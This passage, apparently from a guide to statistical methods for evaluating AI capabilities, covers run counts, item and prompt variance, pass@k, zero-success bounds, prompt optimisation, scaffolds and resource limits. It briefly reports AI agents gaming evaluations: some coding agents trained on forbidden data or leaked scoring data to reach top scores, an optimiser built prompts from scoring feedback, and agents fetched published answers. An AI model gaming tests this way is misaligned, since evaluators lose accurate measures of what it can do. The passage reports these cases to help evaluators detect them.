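Detecting half the difference takes four times as many runs. On 500 items, 36 runs of both systems come to 36,000 trials, which few evaluators will pay for to settle one point. The smallest numbers in the table are a little too low, because the formula treats *s* as known and nobody can estimate it from a single run.

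Even ten runs give only a rough estimate of *s*. If their standard deviation is 1.5 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7, and the number of runs needed to detect 2 points anywhere from 5 to 30. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that results for individual items give a much better estimate. If *p* is the model's success rate on an item, one trial of that item has variance *p*(1 − *p*). When items vary independently, *s*² is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the items, divided by the number of items. Two runs are enough to estimate that average, since it equals half the expected share of items whose result changes between them. If 22.5% of 500 items change, for example,

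*s* = √(0.1125/500) = 0.015, or 1.5 points

and the plausible range is only about 1.4 to 1.6. The shortcut misses anything that affects many items at once, such as an overloaded server on the afternoon of one run, so it is worth spreading the runs over different days and checking that the totals vary about as much as the items predict.

### Fifty-two runs of one task

A business often cares about one job of its own, not the average over 500. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied that situation in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (September 2026). They gave coding agents a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late, and asked them to improve it. They tested each result on a million flights the agents never saw. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, and the starting program scored 0.715.

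Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka combined three agents (scaffolds) with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The averages of the best and worst pairings were 0.0095 apart, while the standard deviation between runs of a typical pairing was 0.0107, so two runs of the same pairing could easily differ by more than those averages did. When they compared two pairings on the same model, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws of three runs each. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

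A larger model from the same family, again with 52 runs per agent, scored 0.0091 higher on average. That gap is 7.1 standard errors, so there is little doubt that the improvement was real on this task. Yet someone who tried each model once would have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time.

A few runs were also useful for getting a better result. If a team made three attempts, rejected any that broke the rules, and kept the one that scored best on a separate set of flights, the median result rose by 0.0081, nearly as much as the larger model added. Ten attempts raised it by 0.0136. The check for rule-breaking is essential because 10 of the 312 runs in the main experiment had trained on forbidden data or used information from the batch of flights they were scoring, and those ten included the seven highest scores.

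These effect sizes come from a single task and may not carry over to others. Even on the same task, the programs kept only a third of their improvement on flights from the following year. The run counts are high because each run here is a single trial, so only more runs can average out the luck, whereas each run on SWE-bench Verified already averages results from 500 items.

### More trials or more items

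The formula for *r* only covers repeated runs of the same items. A difference that holds up over a hundred runs may still be due to which items the benchmark happens to contain. Wang's example is a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which model A always gets 50 right and model B always gets 52. Neither score varies, so B will win every time on those questions. On another 100 questions of the same kind, either model could win, because the number of questions a model gets right varies by about 5 from one set to the next.

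Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, give a formula that separates the two kinds of chance. Let the benchmark have *n* items drawn at random from a wider population, with *k* trials of each. The model's success rate differs from item to item, with mean *m* and variance *v*. A single trial on a randomly chosen item has total variance *m* − *m*². Of this, *v* comes from differences between items, and the rest, *m* − *m*² − *v*, comes from luck within an item. Averaging over *nk* trials reduces the luck, but there are still only *n* items, so the variance of the final score is

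(*m* − *m*² − *v*)/(*nk*) + *v*/*n*

With *n* = 100, *m* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.15, the variance from luck within items is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. With one trial per item, the variance of the score is 0.001 + 0.0015 = 0.0025, and the standard error is 5.0 points. With five trials per item, the variance is 0.0002 + 0.0015 = 0.0017, and the standard error is 4.1 points. More trials can't bring the standard error below 3.9 points.

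If the claim concerns only these 100 items, the term *v*/*n* drops out and repeats do far more good:

| Trials per item | Standard error for these 100 items | Standard error for the wider population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 points | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 1.4 points | 4.1 points |
| 20 | 0.7 points | 3.9 points |
| No limit | 0 | 3.9 points |

For estimating performance on the wider population of items, new items are better than repeats whenever they are available. Running 500 trials on 500 different items would give a standard error of 2.2 points, about half the 4.1 points from 500 trials on 100 items. Repeats make sense mainly when items are scarce, as they often are for long agent tasks that take an expert days to write.

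Repeats can help even less on real data. For an agent running Claude Sonnet on 87 tasks, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) splits the score variance into 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them. By the formula, one run has a standard error of 4.6 points, and unlimited repeats would reduce it only to 4.1.

The column for fixed items applies when only those items matter. Wang's examples are a driving theory test with published questions and specific open problems in mathematics. The column also applies when a company runs the same suite every night to see whether an update broke its product. Most claims about a model's ability in software engineering or biology are about a wider population of items, so their margins of error should include both terms. Even those margins will be too small if the items resemble one another, because the formula assumes independent draws. METR's 77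 tasks for GPT-4o fell into 30 families, so they would have counted as fewer than 77 independent draws.

Repeats are worth more in a comparison than in a single score. When two models take the same items, the evaluator can subtract their results item by item, and much of the variation in difficulty cancels. Writing *w* for each model's luck within items and *v*<sub>d</sub> for the variance across items of the difference between their success rates, the variance of the overall difference is

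(*w*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>)/(*nk*) + *v*<sub>d</sub>/*n*

If the same items are hard for both models, *v*<sub>d</sub> is small. With 100 items, *w* = 0.10 for each model and *v*<sub>d</sub> = 0.02, going from one trial per item to five cuts the standard error from 4.7 points to 2.4. Wang's estimates for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, follow this pattern. For typical pairs of models near 50% accuracy, comparing two separate scores can detect a difference of about 11 points. Comparing item by item or averaging over repeats lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

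Repeating items can't make up for having very few of them. Five tasks give only five per-task differences between two models, however many times the evaluator repeats each task. Even if model A beats model B on all five, a test that only counts wins can't reach significance at the 5% level, because one of two equally good models would win all five 6.25% of the time.

### What mixed models add

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed items, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of items. Evaluators commonly compute a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by √*n*. NIST finds that this gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy, where differences between items don't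 count as error.

The report also demonstrates a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it treats each result as the outcome of a contest between the ability of the model and the difficulty of the item:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

where *p* is the chance of success. The difficulties are random draws from a common distribution, usually a bell curve, and the software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. NIST applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages, with narrower margins of error.

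The method gets its extra precision from extra assumptions. Its narrow margins may be wrong if the difficulties don't follow the assumed distribution, or if an item that is easy for one model is hard for another of equal ability. The method offers some ways to check these assumptions. An evaluator with one model and forty items probably gains little from it and can use the variance formula instead. It is more useful when an evaluator tests many models on the same items, because every model's results then help estimate how hard each item is.

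It also shows where repeats would help. Models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. One task has word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their scores varied more from one table question to another than between logic questions. An evaluator who wanted a tighter estimate should therefore write more table questions and run more trials of the logic questions, even though the average scores are similar.

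### pass@k and pass^k

Besides the average success rate, evaluators can report two other summaries of repeated trials: pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. Pass@k suits a user who can recognise a good result and try again, such as an attacker who sees at once whether an exploit works. Pass^k suits tasks that must succeed every time, as when an airline's agent applies the refund policy to each customer.

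To estimate them, the evaluator runs *t* trials of each item, where *t* is at least *k*, and counts the successes *c*. There are C(*t*, *k*) ways to choose *k* of the *t* trials. The estimates for one item are the share of those choices that contain at least one success, and the share that contain nothing but successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(*t* − *c*, *k*)/C(*t*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*t*, *k*)

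The benchmark's figure is the average over all items. For an item with 8 successes in 10 trials, pass^5 is C(8, 5)/C(10, 5) = 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed rate to the fifth power gives 0.8⁵ = 33%, which is too high on average because chance errors in the rate don't cancel when it is raised to a power.

Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview, in one of the two scaffolds, had an average success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The average alone doesn't determine the other two. If the model had a 34.4% chance on every item, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. If it always solved some items and never solved the rest, all three figures would be 34.4%. The real figures lie between these extremes because the model solves some bugs almost every time, solves others occasionally, and fails on nearly half even with five attempts.

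Podivilov and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 five times on a smaller set of 32 scenarios, with similar results. Fifteen scenarios passed in all five runs and only one failed in all five, which works out to a pass^5 of 47% and a pass@5 of 97%. The average pass rate was 72.5%. Because the same 160 trials can produce such different figures, a report that gives either pass@*k* or pass^*k* should always include *k* and the average rate.

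Pass@k also rewards guessing. On four-option questions, a model that guesses at random has a 25% chance of being right on each trial and a pass@5 of 76%. Pass@k therefore suits tasks where a lucky success is as good as any other. It also assumes that each trial starts afresh, which is different from letting the model submit several answers within one trial.

### Whether newer models are more consistent

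*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether consistency has improved along with accuracy. Fifteen models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, attempted the 165 questions in GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench that had passed a check for errors. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it.

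Their measure of consistency for one task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. It equals 1 if every attempt has the same result, 0.36 if one attempt differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. A benchmark's consistency score is the average over its tasks.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and even those from 2026 did not reliably improve on it across both benchmarks. Overall reliability, which also covers how well a model predicts its own failures and copes with changes such as rewording, rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. The models tended to take similar kinds of action in each attempt but in a different order, which Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". They also used widely varying amounts of text and computation between attempts, especially on GAIA, so costs are hard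 to predict.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to approach a task. A simpler explanation for part of this may be that the measure gives a perfect score to a model that fails a task five times out of five, so a weak model can look consistent on hard tasks it never solves. Pass^k doesn't have this problem, since it counts only successes.

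With five attempts, the measure also somewhat overstates consistency. A task that a model solves half the time has a true consistency of 0, but five attempts will give it 0.2 on average, because small samples often split unevenly by chance. Correcting for this would make the models look less consistent and strengthen the main finding. However, the study used only one scaffold per benchmark, and the near-identical repeats in *cua-speedrun* show that some current agents are very consistent on some tasks.

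### What zero successes can rule out

Evaluators often run five trials, see five failures, and report that the model can't do the task. If the model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of failing every one of *t* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*t*</sup>. The largest *p* that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*t*</sup>

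If a model fails all five trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true success rate is 1 − 0.549, or about 45%. By the same reasoning, a model that succeeds in all five could have a true rate as low as 55%, so five successes are weak evidence that it does something dependably.

| Trials, all failures | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
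| 299 | 1% |

Above about 20 trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

The number of trials to run depends on how many attempts the people of concern could make. If someone gets only one attempt, ruling out success rates above 5% may be enough. At a 5% success rate, someone who can make 50 attempts and recognise a success would succeed at least once 92% of the time. An evaluator worried about that person needs to rule out much lower rates, which takes more than 59 failures.

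Pooling items tightens the bound on the average success rate but not on the rate for each item. A model that fails all five trials on each of 40 items has failed 200 times, so its average success rate over those items is probably below 1.5%. Any single item could still have a success rate of 45%, because one such item among 40 adds only about 1.1 points to the average. If a single success would be dangerous, as with a working attack on a power grid, the evaluator should run extra trials on the items where the model came closest to succeeding.

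All these bounds hold only for the condition that produced the failures.

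## How many prompt wordings to try

An evaluator who has run one prompt fifty times knows that prompt's score precisely, but may know little about how the model would score with an equally sensible prompt. The number of wordings worth trying depends on how much scores vary between them, and on whether the evaluator is making a claim about the model's typical performance or the most it can do.

### What can vary in a prompt

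In the log-file example, the evaluator could ask for "users who logged in three days in a row" or "users with a streak of three consecutive days". They could request a bare program or one inside a marked block, and could include a worked example. They could tell the model to think through the date formats before writing any code. They could also state the token budget, so that the model can test its program if there is room.

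Some of these changes shouldn't matter to anyone who understands the task, while others help the model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats wordings as interchangeable only if they keep the same task, answer format, reasoning level and scoring. Worked examples, instructions to reason and information about the budget are better treated as separate elicitation conditions, because an average of scores with and without step-by-step reasoning, for example, describes neither condition.

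One of the wordings in Messing's own data broke this rule. The other four gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and differences among them accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. The fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the output limit cut off many of the responses. Marking those responses wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

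### How much wording matters for recent models

Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that changing a prompt's format can greatly change results. Messing cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone changed one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, relabelling the options from "A:" to "(1)" completely reversed the ranking of four open models.

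*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this to how answers were scored. Many of the early studies used log-likelihood scoring, in which the model never writes an answer. Instead, the software takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its choice. Other studies searched the reply for an exact string, so a correct answer in an unexpected form counted as wrong.

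Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. Under log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% on ARC-Challenge, with a standard deviation of 28 points between templates. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when a second language model marked written answers instead. The change also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, rankings were stable both under this method and with a marking program that recognised equivalent expressions, so a language model isn't the only remedy.

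Results on individual items can change with the wording even when the average score is stable. Human annotators checked the answers to 300 of the questions under all twelve templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 52%. An evaluator who cares about one particular item therefore needs several wordings, even if the benchmark score hardly moves.

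*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gives a less reassuring picture of newer models. The study added typos, padding and paraphrases to six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the lowest score within each kind of change. Typos and spacing errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points on average and GPT-5's, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3. Paraphrases lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points respectively. A single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

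These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary rewording. Choosing the lowest score in each group exaggerates the typical drop, and Romanou and colleagues ran each variant only once, so chance differences between runs look like prompt effects. They therefore treat their estimate, up to half of the variance, as an upper bound on how much prompt changes explain. But the drop from typos is large enough to matter for some claims. A company whose customers type carelessly should include typos among its wordings, while an evaluator asking what a skilled attacker could get from a model can leave them out.

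### Treating prompts as a sample

Evaluators can use generalizability theory to work out how many prompt wordings a claim about typical performance needs. Educational researchers developed it to separate a pupil's ability from the luck of which questions and examiners the pupil got. In a capability evaluation, the models take the place of the pupils. The theory treats the prompt as a random draw from all the prompts the evaluator would have accepted, and each run as a random draw from all the runs that might have happened.

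A model's score in one run is then a sum of five parts:

score = overall average + model + prompt + model-by-prompt interaction + run

The model part is how far this model's long-run average is above or below the other models'. The prompt part is how much easier or harder a wording makes the task for every model. The interaction is how much a wording suits this model in particular, and the run part is the remaining random variation.

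Take an invented benchmark where scores vary with a variance of 100 between models, 4 between prompts, 16 from the interaction and 9 between runs. The corresponding standard deviations are 10, 2, 4 and 3 percentage points. If the evaluator averages over *n* prompts with *r* runs of each, the dependability coefficient is the share of the variance in the averages that comes from real differences between models:

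dependability = 100/(100 + 4/*n* + 16/*n* + 9/(*nr*))

With one prompt and one run, this is 100/129, or 0.78.

| Design | Runs per model | Dependability | Typical error of a model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1 run | 1 | 0.78 | 5.4 points |
| 1 prompt, 5 runs | 5 | 0.82 | 4.7 points |
| 1 prompt, unlimited runs | no limit | 0.83 | 4.5 points |
| 3 prompts, 1 run each | 3 | 0.91 | 3.1 points |
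| 5 prompts, 1 run each | 5 | 0.95 | 2.4 points |
| 10 prompts, 1 run each | 10 | 0.97 | 1.7 points |

Running five prompts once each removes far more error than running one prompt five times, for the same compute. Repeating a prompt averages out only the random variation between runs, while using new prompts also averages out the prompt and interaction effects. On this benchmark, adding prompts beyond about five reduces the error only slightly.

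If all the models take the same prompts, a wording that lowers every model's score equally doesn't change their ranking. An evaluator who cares only about the ranking can therefore drop the prompt term from the formula, which gives a related figure called the generalizability coefficient. For one prompt and one run, it is 100/125, or 0.80. The interaction term stays in the formula because the interaction can put models in the wrong order.

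To estimate the four variances, the evaluator runs a small pilot in which every model meets every prompt at least twice:

1. The spread between repeats of the same model and prompt gives the run variance.
2. The evaluator averages the repeats, then subtracts each model's average and each prompt's average. The spread that remains comes from the interaction, plus the run variance divided by the number of repeats.
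3. The spread of the prompt averages and the spread of the model averages give the other two variances, after a correction for the noise that the interaction and the runs add to those averages.

The mixed models from the previous section can do all three steps at once, and they also cope with missing results.

If a company has already fixed the instructions its product will use, those instructions are part of the system under test, not a sample of possible wordings. Repeating the test with the same instructions is then the right way to improve the estimate, because other wordings would test a different product.

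### A tutorial on prompts, models and runs

Kishore (2026) works through the method for applied linguists in the tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* The tutorial uses simulated data, so its numbers illustrate the method but are not evidence about real models. Unlike a capability evaluation, it uses language models as examiners, and it measures 120 written requests by learners of English. Three models rate each request from 0 to 5 under four wordings of the same instructions, with five runs of each combination, which makes 7,200 ratings.

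Real differences between the requests account for 67.5% of the variance in the ratings. The largest source of error, at 9.5%, is that models differ in which requests they rate higher. Variation between runs accounts for 6.7%. Prompts account for 3.3% because some produce higher ratings overall, and another 3.2% because they change which requests are rated higher. The rest comes from some models giving higher ratings overall (4.8%) and from particular combinations of prompt and model (5.0%).

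| Wordings × models × runs | Ratings per request | Dependability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.91 |

Most studies of this kind only check whether repeated runs agree. In the simulation, repeated runs agree very well (the median is 0.93, where 1 is perfect), but a single rating has a dependability of only 0.67. The second and third rows are the most relevant comparison for a capability evaluation because both use a single model. In that comparison, four wordings do better than five repeats and cost less.

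Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, mainly to estimate the prompt variance properly. With four wordings, the estimate of 0.053 has a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. By the usual formula for the variance of a normal sample, the true variance could be up to about 14 times the estimate with four wordings, 6 times with six, and 3.3 times with ten. The wordings should also differ without changing the task, because near-copies hide the variation and changes to the task exaggerate it. Kishore suggests that two experts confirm beforehand that the wordings are equivalent.

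The simulation deliberately makes the models reward longer requests more than human examiners do. Averaging over prompts and models doesn't reveal this, because every combination has the same bias. Real data can show the same pattern. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only about 15% of the error. A capability evaluation has the same problem when every prompt runs through one faulty scaffold.

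### Limits of the dependability coefficient

The coefficient depends on how much the models differ. If the variance between models in the invented benchmark were 4 instead of 100, as it might be for a few close competitors, five prompts would give a dependability of 0.41 instead of 0.95, even though the prompts would be no worse. A high coefficient from a varied group of models is therefore not good evidence that the same prompts can reliably separate the top two.

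The generalizability coefficient is also very imprecise when estimated from few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used five models to estimate it for a set of safety tests and got 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is compatible with both a useless measurement and a good one.

It is often better to report error in points. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, uses the smallest gap between two systems that would count as significant. For the invented benchmark, with both models taking the same prompts, this is

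1.96 × √(2 × (16/*n* + 9/(*nr*)))

The gap is 13.9 points with one prompt and one run, 11.7 points with one prompt and five runs, and 6.2 points with five prompts and one run each. The formula doesn't include the variance between models, so it avoids both problems.

Anand also shows that adding items can't make up for not varying another part of the evaluation. The study covers benchmarks where a language model marks the answers, so the choice of judge corresponds to the choice of prompt here. With a single judge drawn from six current models, the generalizability coefficient on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, could not exceed 0.798, however many questions the evaluator added. By the same algebra, using a single prompt in the invented benchmark limits the coefficient to 100/116, or 0.86, for any number of items and runs.

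If the claim concerns a wider population of tasks, new items are usually more useful than new wordings or repeats. On MMLU, differences between items made up about 80% of the variance in Messing's estimate. As the budget grew, the best strategy was to add items until the pool of 200 ran out, then add wordings. At larger budgets, this roughly halved the error compared with running every item under one prompt.

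An evaluator can also vary the wording without running more trials. Each item gets one of five wordings, with the wordings spread evenly over the benchmark, and every model gets the same assignment. The final score then doesn't depend on a single wording, but the evaluator can't tell whether a particular item was hard or badly worded.

### Searching for the best prompt

Suppose a model scores 40%, 41%, 42% and 43% with four wordings and 70% with a fifth. The average, 47%, is a fair forecast for a business whose staff use all five, but it doesn't measure the most the model can do. If the 70% holds up on new items, the model can solve 70% of such tasks, and the other four wordings under-elicited it.

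Random rewording is an inefficient way to find a prompt that elicits a capability. If 5% of reasonable wordings would work, ten random ones would all fail 60% of the time. A directed search is more efficient because it uses the failures to decide what to try next.

Automated prompt optimisation uses a program to run candidate prompts on the tuning set, keep the ones that score best and make new candidates from them. Some optimisers have a second language model read the failed trials and rewrite the instructions. Others copy successful trials into the prompt as worked examples. *DSPy* (2023), which introduced a widely used framework for such searches, proposes that comparisons between models should name both the program and the search strategy, so that other people can repeat them.

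The benefit was clear for models from 2024 and early 2025. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods. The best method for each model raised its average score by about 6 points over the standard prompt, and rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Most of the gain came from telling the model to reason step by step. Average scores rose from 61.4% to 66.2% with that instruction, and only to 66.3% with prompt optimisers. The one reasoning model, o3-mini, gained 2.3 points, probably because it already reasoned without being told to.

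Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimization before Evaluation* that anyone choosing a model for a product should first optimise the prompt for each candidate. They did this for five models from 2024 on eight datasets. The model rankings before and after optimisation had an average correlation of only 0.23, and the smallest model moved into first place on a set of school mathematics problems. They ran each optimisation once, so some of the reordering may be due to chance.

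Results for newer models are mixed. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez et al., 2026) tested six prompt optimisers on eight models and scored the final prompts on 559 chess puzzles that the optimisers hadn't seen. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved from 26.3% to 33.9%, overtaking two models that had started ahead of it. Four models showed no significant gain. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored no higher on average with any of the six optimisers, and one that added worked examples lowered its score from 31.7% to 23.2%.

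Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, offer an explanation for such differences. A better prompt can fix misunderstood instructions and badly formatted answers, but it can't supply missing knowledge or allow a longer answer. When they limited the output to 150 tokens, all six of their approaches scored at the bottom of the scale. On 190 questions from GPQA Diamond, five approaches scored between 85.3% and 86.8%. Several of their other tests had only 20 items, too few to rule out modest gains. Still, their explanation is another reason to sort failures by cause before searching for a better prompt. If most failures come from exhausted budgets or missing facts, the evaluator should change the budget or the tools instead.

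Yang and Li found one large gain, on a financial-analysis task where an optimiser raised GPT-6's score by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute about a quarter of that gain to rules in the new prompt that the optimiser had pieced together from the scoring feedback. Testing the prompt on fresh items wouldn't expose the problem, because the same scoring rules apply to them. Someone has to read the winning prompt and remove anything that helps only with the marking.

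Rescoring the winning prompt on fresh items removes the luck involved in picking it. If forty equally good prompts each get a score with an independent standard error of 3 points, the best will appear about 6.5 points better than it is. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) tested 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments. On the group of comments where accuracy was lowest, the best prompt beat the original by 1.9 points, but chance alone would give the best of 36 an average gain of 2.7.

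Evaluators also have to repeat the search for each model. Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that significantly improved one model on its weakest group, but none of the gains held on two other models. In the chess study, 31 of 49 prompt transfers to another model raised the average score and 16 lowered it. The prompt that helped Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite most made five of the other seven models worse. Giving every model the prompt that worked best for one of them would therefore favour that model.

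Cost limits how many prompts an evaluator can test. The chess study, with 141 optimisation runs, cost about $800 because each trial was a short answer. An optimiser that tests 40 prompts on 50 tuning items needs 2,000 trials, which cost $20 at one cent each but $10,000 for an agent task at $5 each. For expensive tasks, an evaluator will usually do better to write a few prompts by hand, each aimed at a failure seen in the trajectories.

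## Which tools and scaffolds to try

A better prompt can't help a model that has no way to run its program, or one whose scaffold discards the error message before the model reads it. The evaluator has to change the tools or the scaffold instead. That takes more work than rewording, because someone has to build and debug each version, and few evaluators can afford more than two or three. (Many researchers call the scaffold a harness.)

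### How the common designs work

The simplest scaffold is a loop of acting and observing, which researchers usually call ReAct. In the log-file example it would go like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task and a description of the tools.
2. The model writes a short thought and a tool call, such as a command that prints the first ten lines of the log.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the conversation.
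4. The model reads the whole conversation and makes its next call. The cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or the budget runs out.

The loop can save a trial when a mistake produces an error message, as with the oddly formatted dates. It helps less when there is no error message. If the model early on treats "three days in a row" as three logins within 72 hours, its program will run without errors and give the wrong count.

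Long trials can also exceed the amount of text the model can take in. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran the open model Qwen3.8-27B in mini-SWE-agent, a bare loop that never shortens its history, and 11 of 45 trials on hard coding tasks ended this way. The coding products Claude Code and OpenCode, which summarise a long history, each lost at most one trial to overflow. But they solved only 3 of those 11 tasks between them, so the overflow in mini-SWE-agent probably prevented few successes.

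A planner with an executor splits the work into two phases. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested a version in which the planner has no tools. It reads the question, writes a bulleted plan and restates the required answer format. The executor then starts from a fresh prompt, receives the plan and carries it out with tools. This can help a model that gets caught up in details and loses track of the question. But the planner hasn't seen the log file, so its plan may assume a single date format, and the executor may stick to the plan even after seeing evidence against it.

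Before every action in METR's scaffold Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy, several actors each propose a next action in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The advisor, actors and raters are separate calls to the same model. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action. This automates what METR's staff did by hand when they repaired GPT-4o's failed trials.

Raters help most when the actors make different mistakes. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and each step has a 2% chance of a mistake that ruins the trial. A simple loop succeeds 36% of the time. If three actors err independently and the raters always recognise a sound action, almost every trial succeeds. If all three actors share half of their mistakes, the success rate is only about 60%. Misreading "three days in a row" is probably a shared mistake, and the raters may make it too.

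Starace also tested a scaffold similar to Triframe that uses less compute, with one planner, one actor and one rater. The rater checks the answer only after the actor has submitted it. If the rater objects, the planner revises the plan and the actor tries again. This check catches a badly formatted answer, but not an action that deletes the log file halfway through.

Any design that passes work between several calls can also lose information. *Safety Under Scaffolding* includes a scaffold that breaks each question into parts for separate workers. On multiple-choice questions, it left the answer options out of most workers' instructions, and average scores fell by 7.3 percentage points. A simple loop and a multi-agent scaffold that kept the options each changed the average by less than a point. The tests measured safety behaviour, but the same fault would spoil a capability test.

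### What a shell, a browser and file tools add

A shell lets the model run programs, read error messages and install software. File tools let it read or edit particular lines without printing the whole file. Web search returns short extracts, while a browser lets the model follow links and read whole pages, which usually takes many more steps.

A strong model may not need all of these. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 35 or 36 in each of three ordinary runs, 36 and 37 without the file-editing tools, and 34 without a shell, which left it unable to run any code. The fixes for these bugs are public, so memory may have helped, and removing the shell would probably hurt a model more if it had to work with an unfamiliar log file.

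An agent sometimes does better with fewer tools. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

Tools also have to work in the test environment. OpenCode downloads its search program at first use, which fails on a computer with no internet connection. On the 45 hard tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's solve rate was 11 points lower without the program than with it already installed. The difference was only about 2 points on about 420 easier tasks, so much of the 11 may be chance, but a missing program is easy to fix.

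Internet access can change what a test measures. In Liu and Han's early runs, where agents could reach the web, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 trials (71%), and Claude models in 4 of 445. CAISI had found hardly any such lookups on the same benchmark, so a low rate for one set of models is weak evidence of a low rate for another. Liu and Han discarded the results and blocked the network. If the people the evaluation is concerned about would have internet access, the evaluator could instead allow it and block the sites that hold the answers.

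### Memory and time limits of the test machine

An agent that runs programs needs memory and processor time, and a trial can fail because the test machine runs out. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured this by running the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six resource settings. It used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that each come with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. The strictest setting killed a trial as soon as it exceeded the recommendation, and the loosest had no cap.

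The uncapped score was 6 points higher than the strict one. The gain had two parts:

- Between one and three times the recommended resources, the share of trials lost to machine errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but scores didn't change significantly. Most of the trials that crashed were going to fail anyway.
- Beyond three times, scores rose faster than errors fell. Agents could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites.

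In one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing the usual Python data-science packages, and a tight memory limit ends the trial before they have written any code. Others do the mathematics with the standard library and finish. The same memory limit can therefore favour one AI model over another. Tasks that need less memory are less sensitive to the limit. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten trials each, raising memory to five times the baseline added only 1.5 points.

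Anthropic recommends setting two resource levels for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the trial is killed. The gap should absorb brief spikes in use without changing the score, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0 a limit of three times the recommended resources did this. Terminal-Bench used the same method to reset its limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. The generous setting is the relevant one for claiming that a model cannot do something, because almost anyone can rent a bigger machine.

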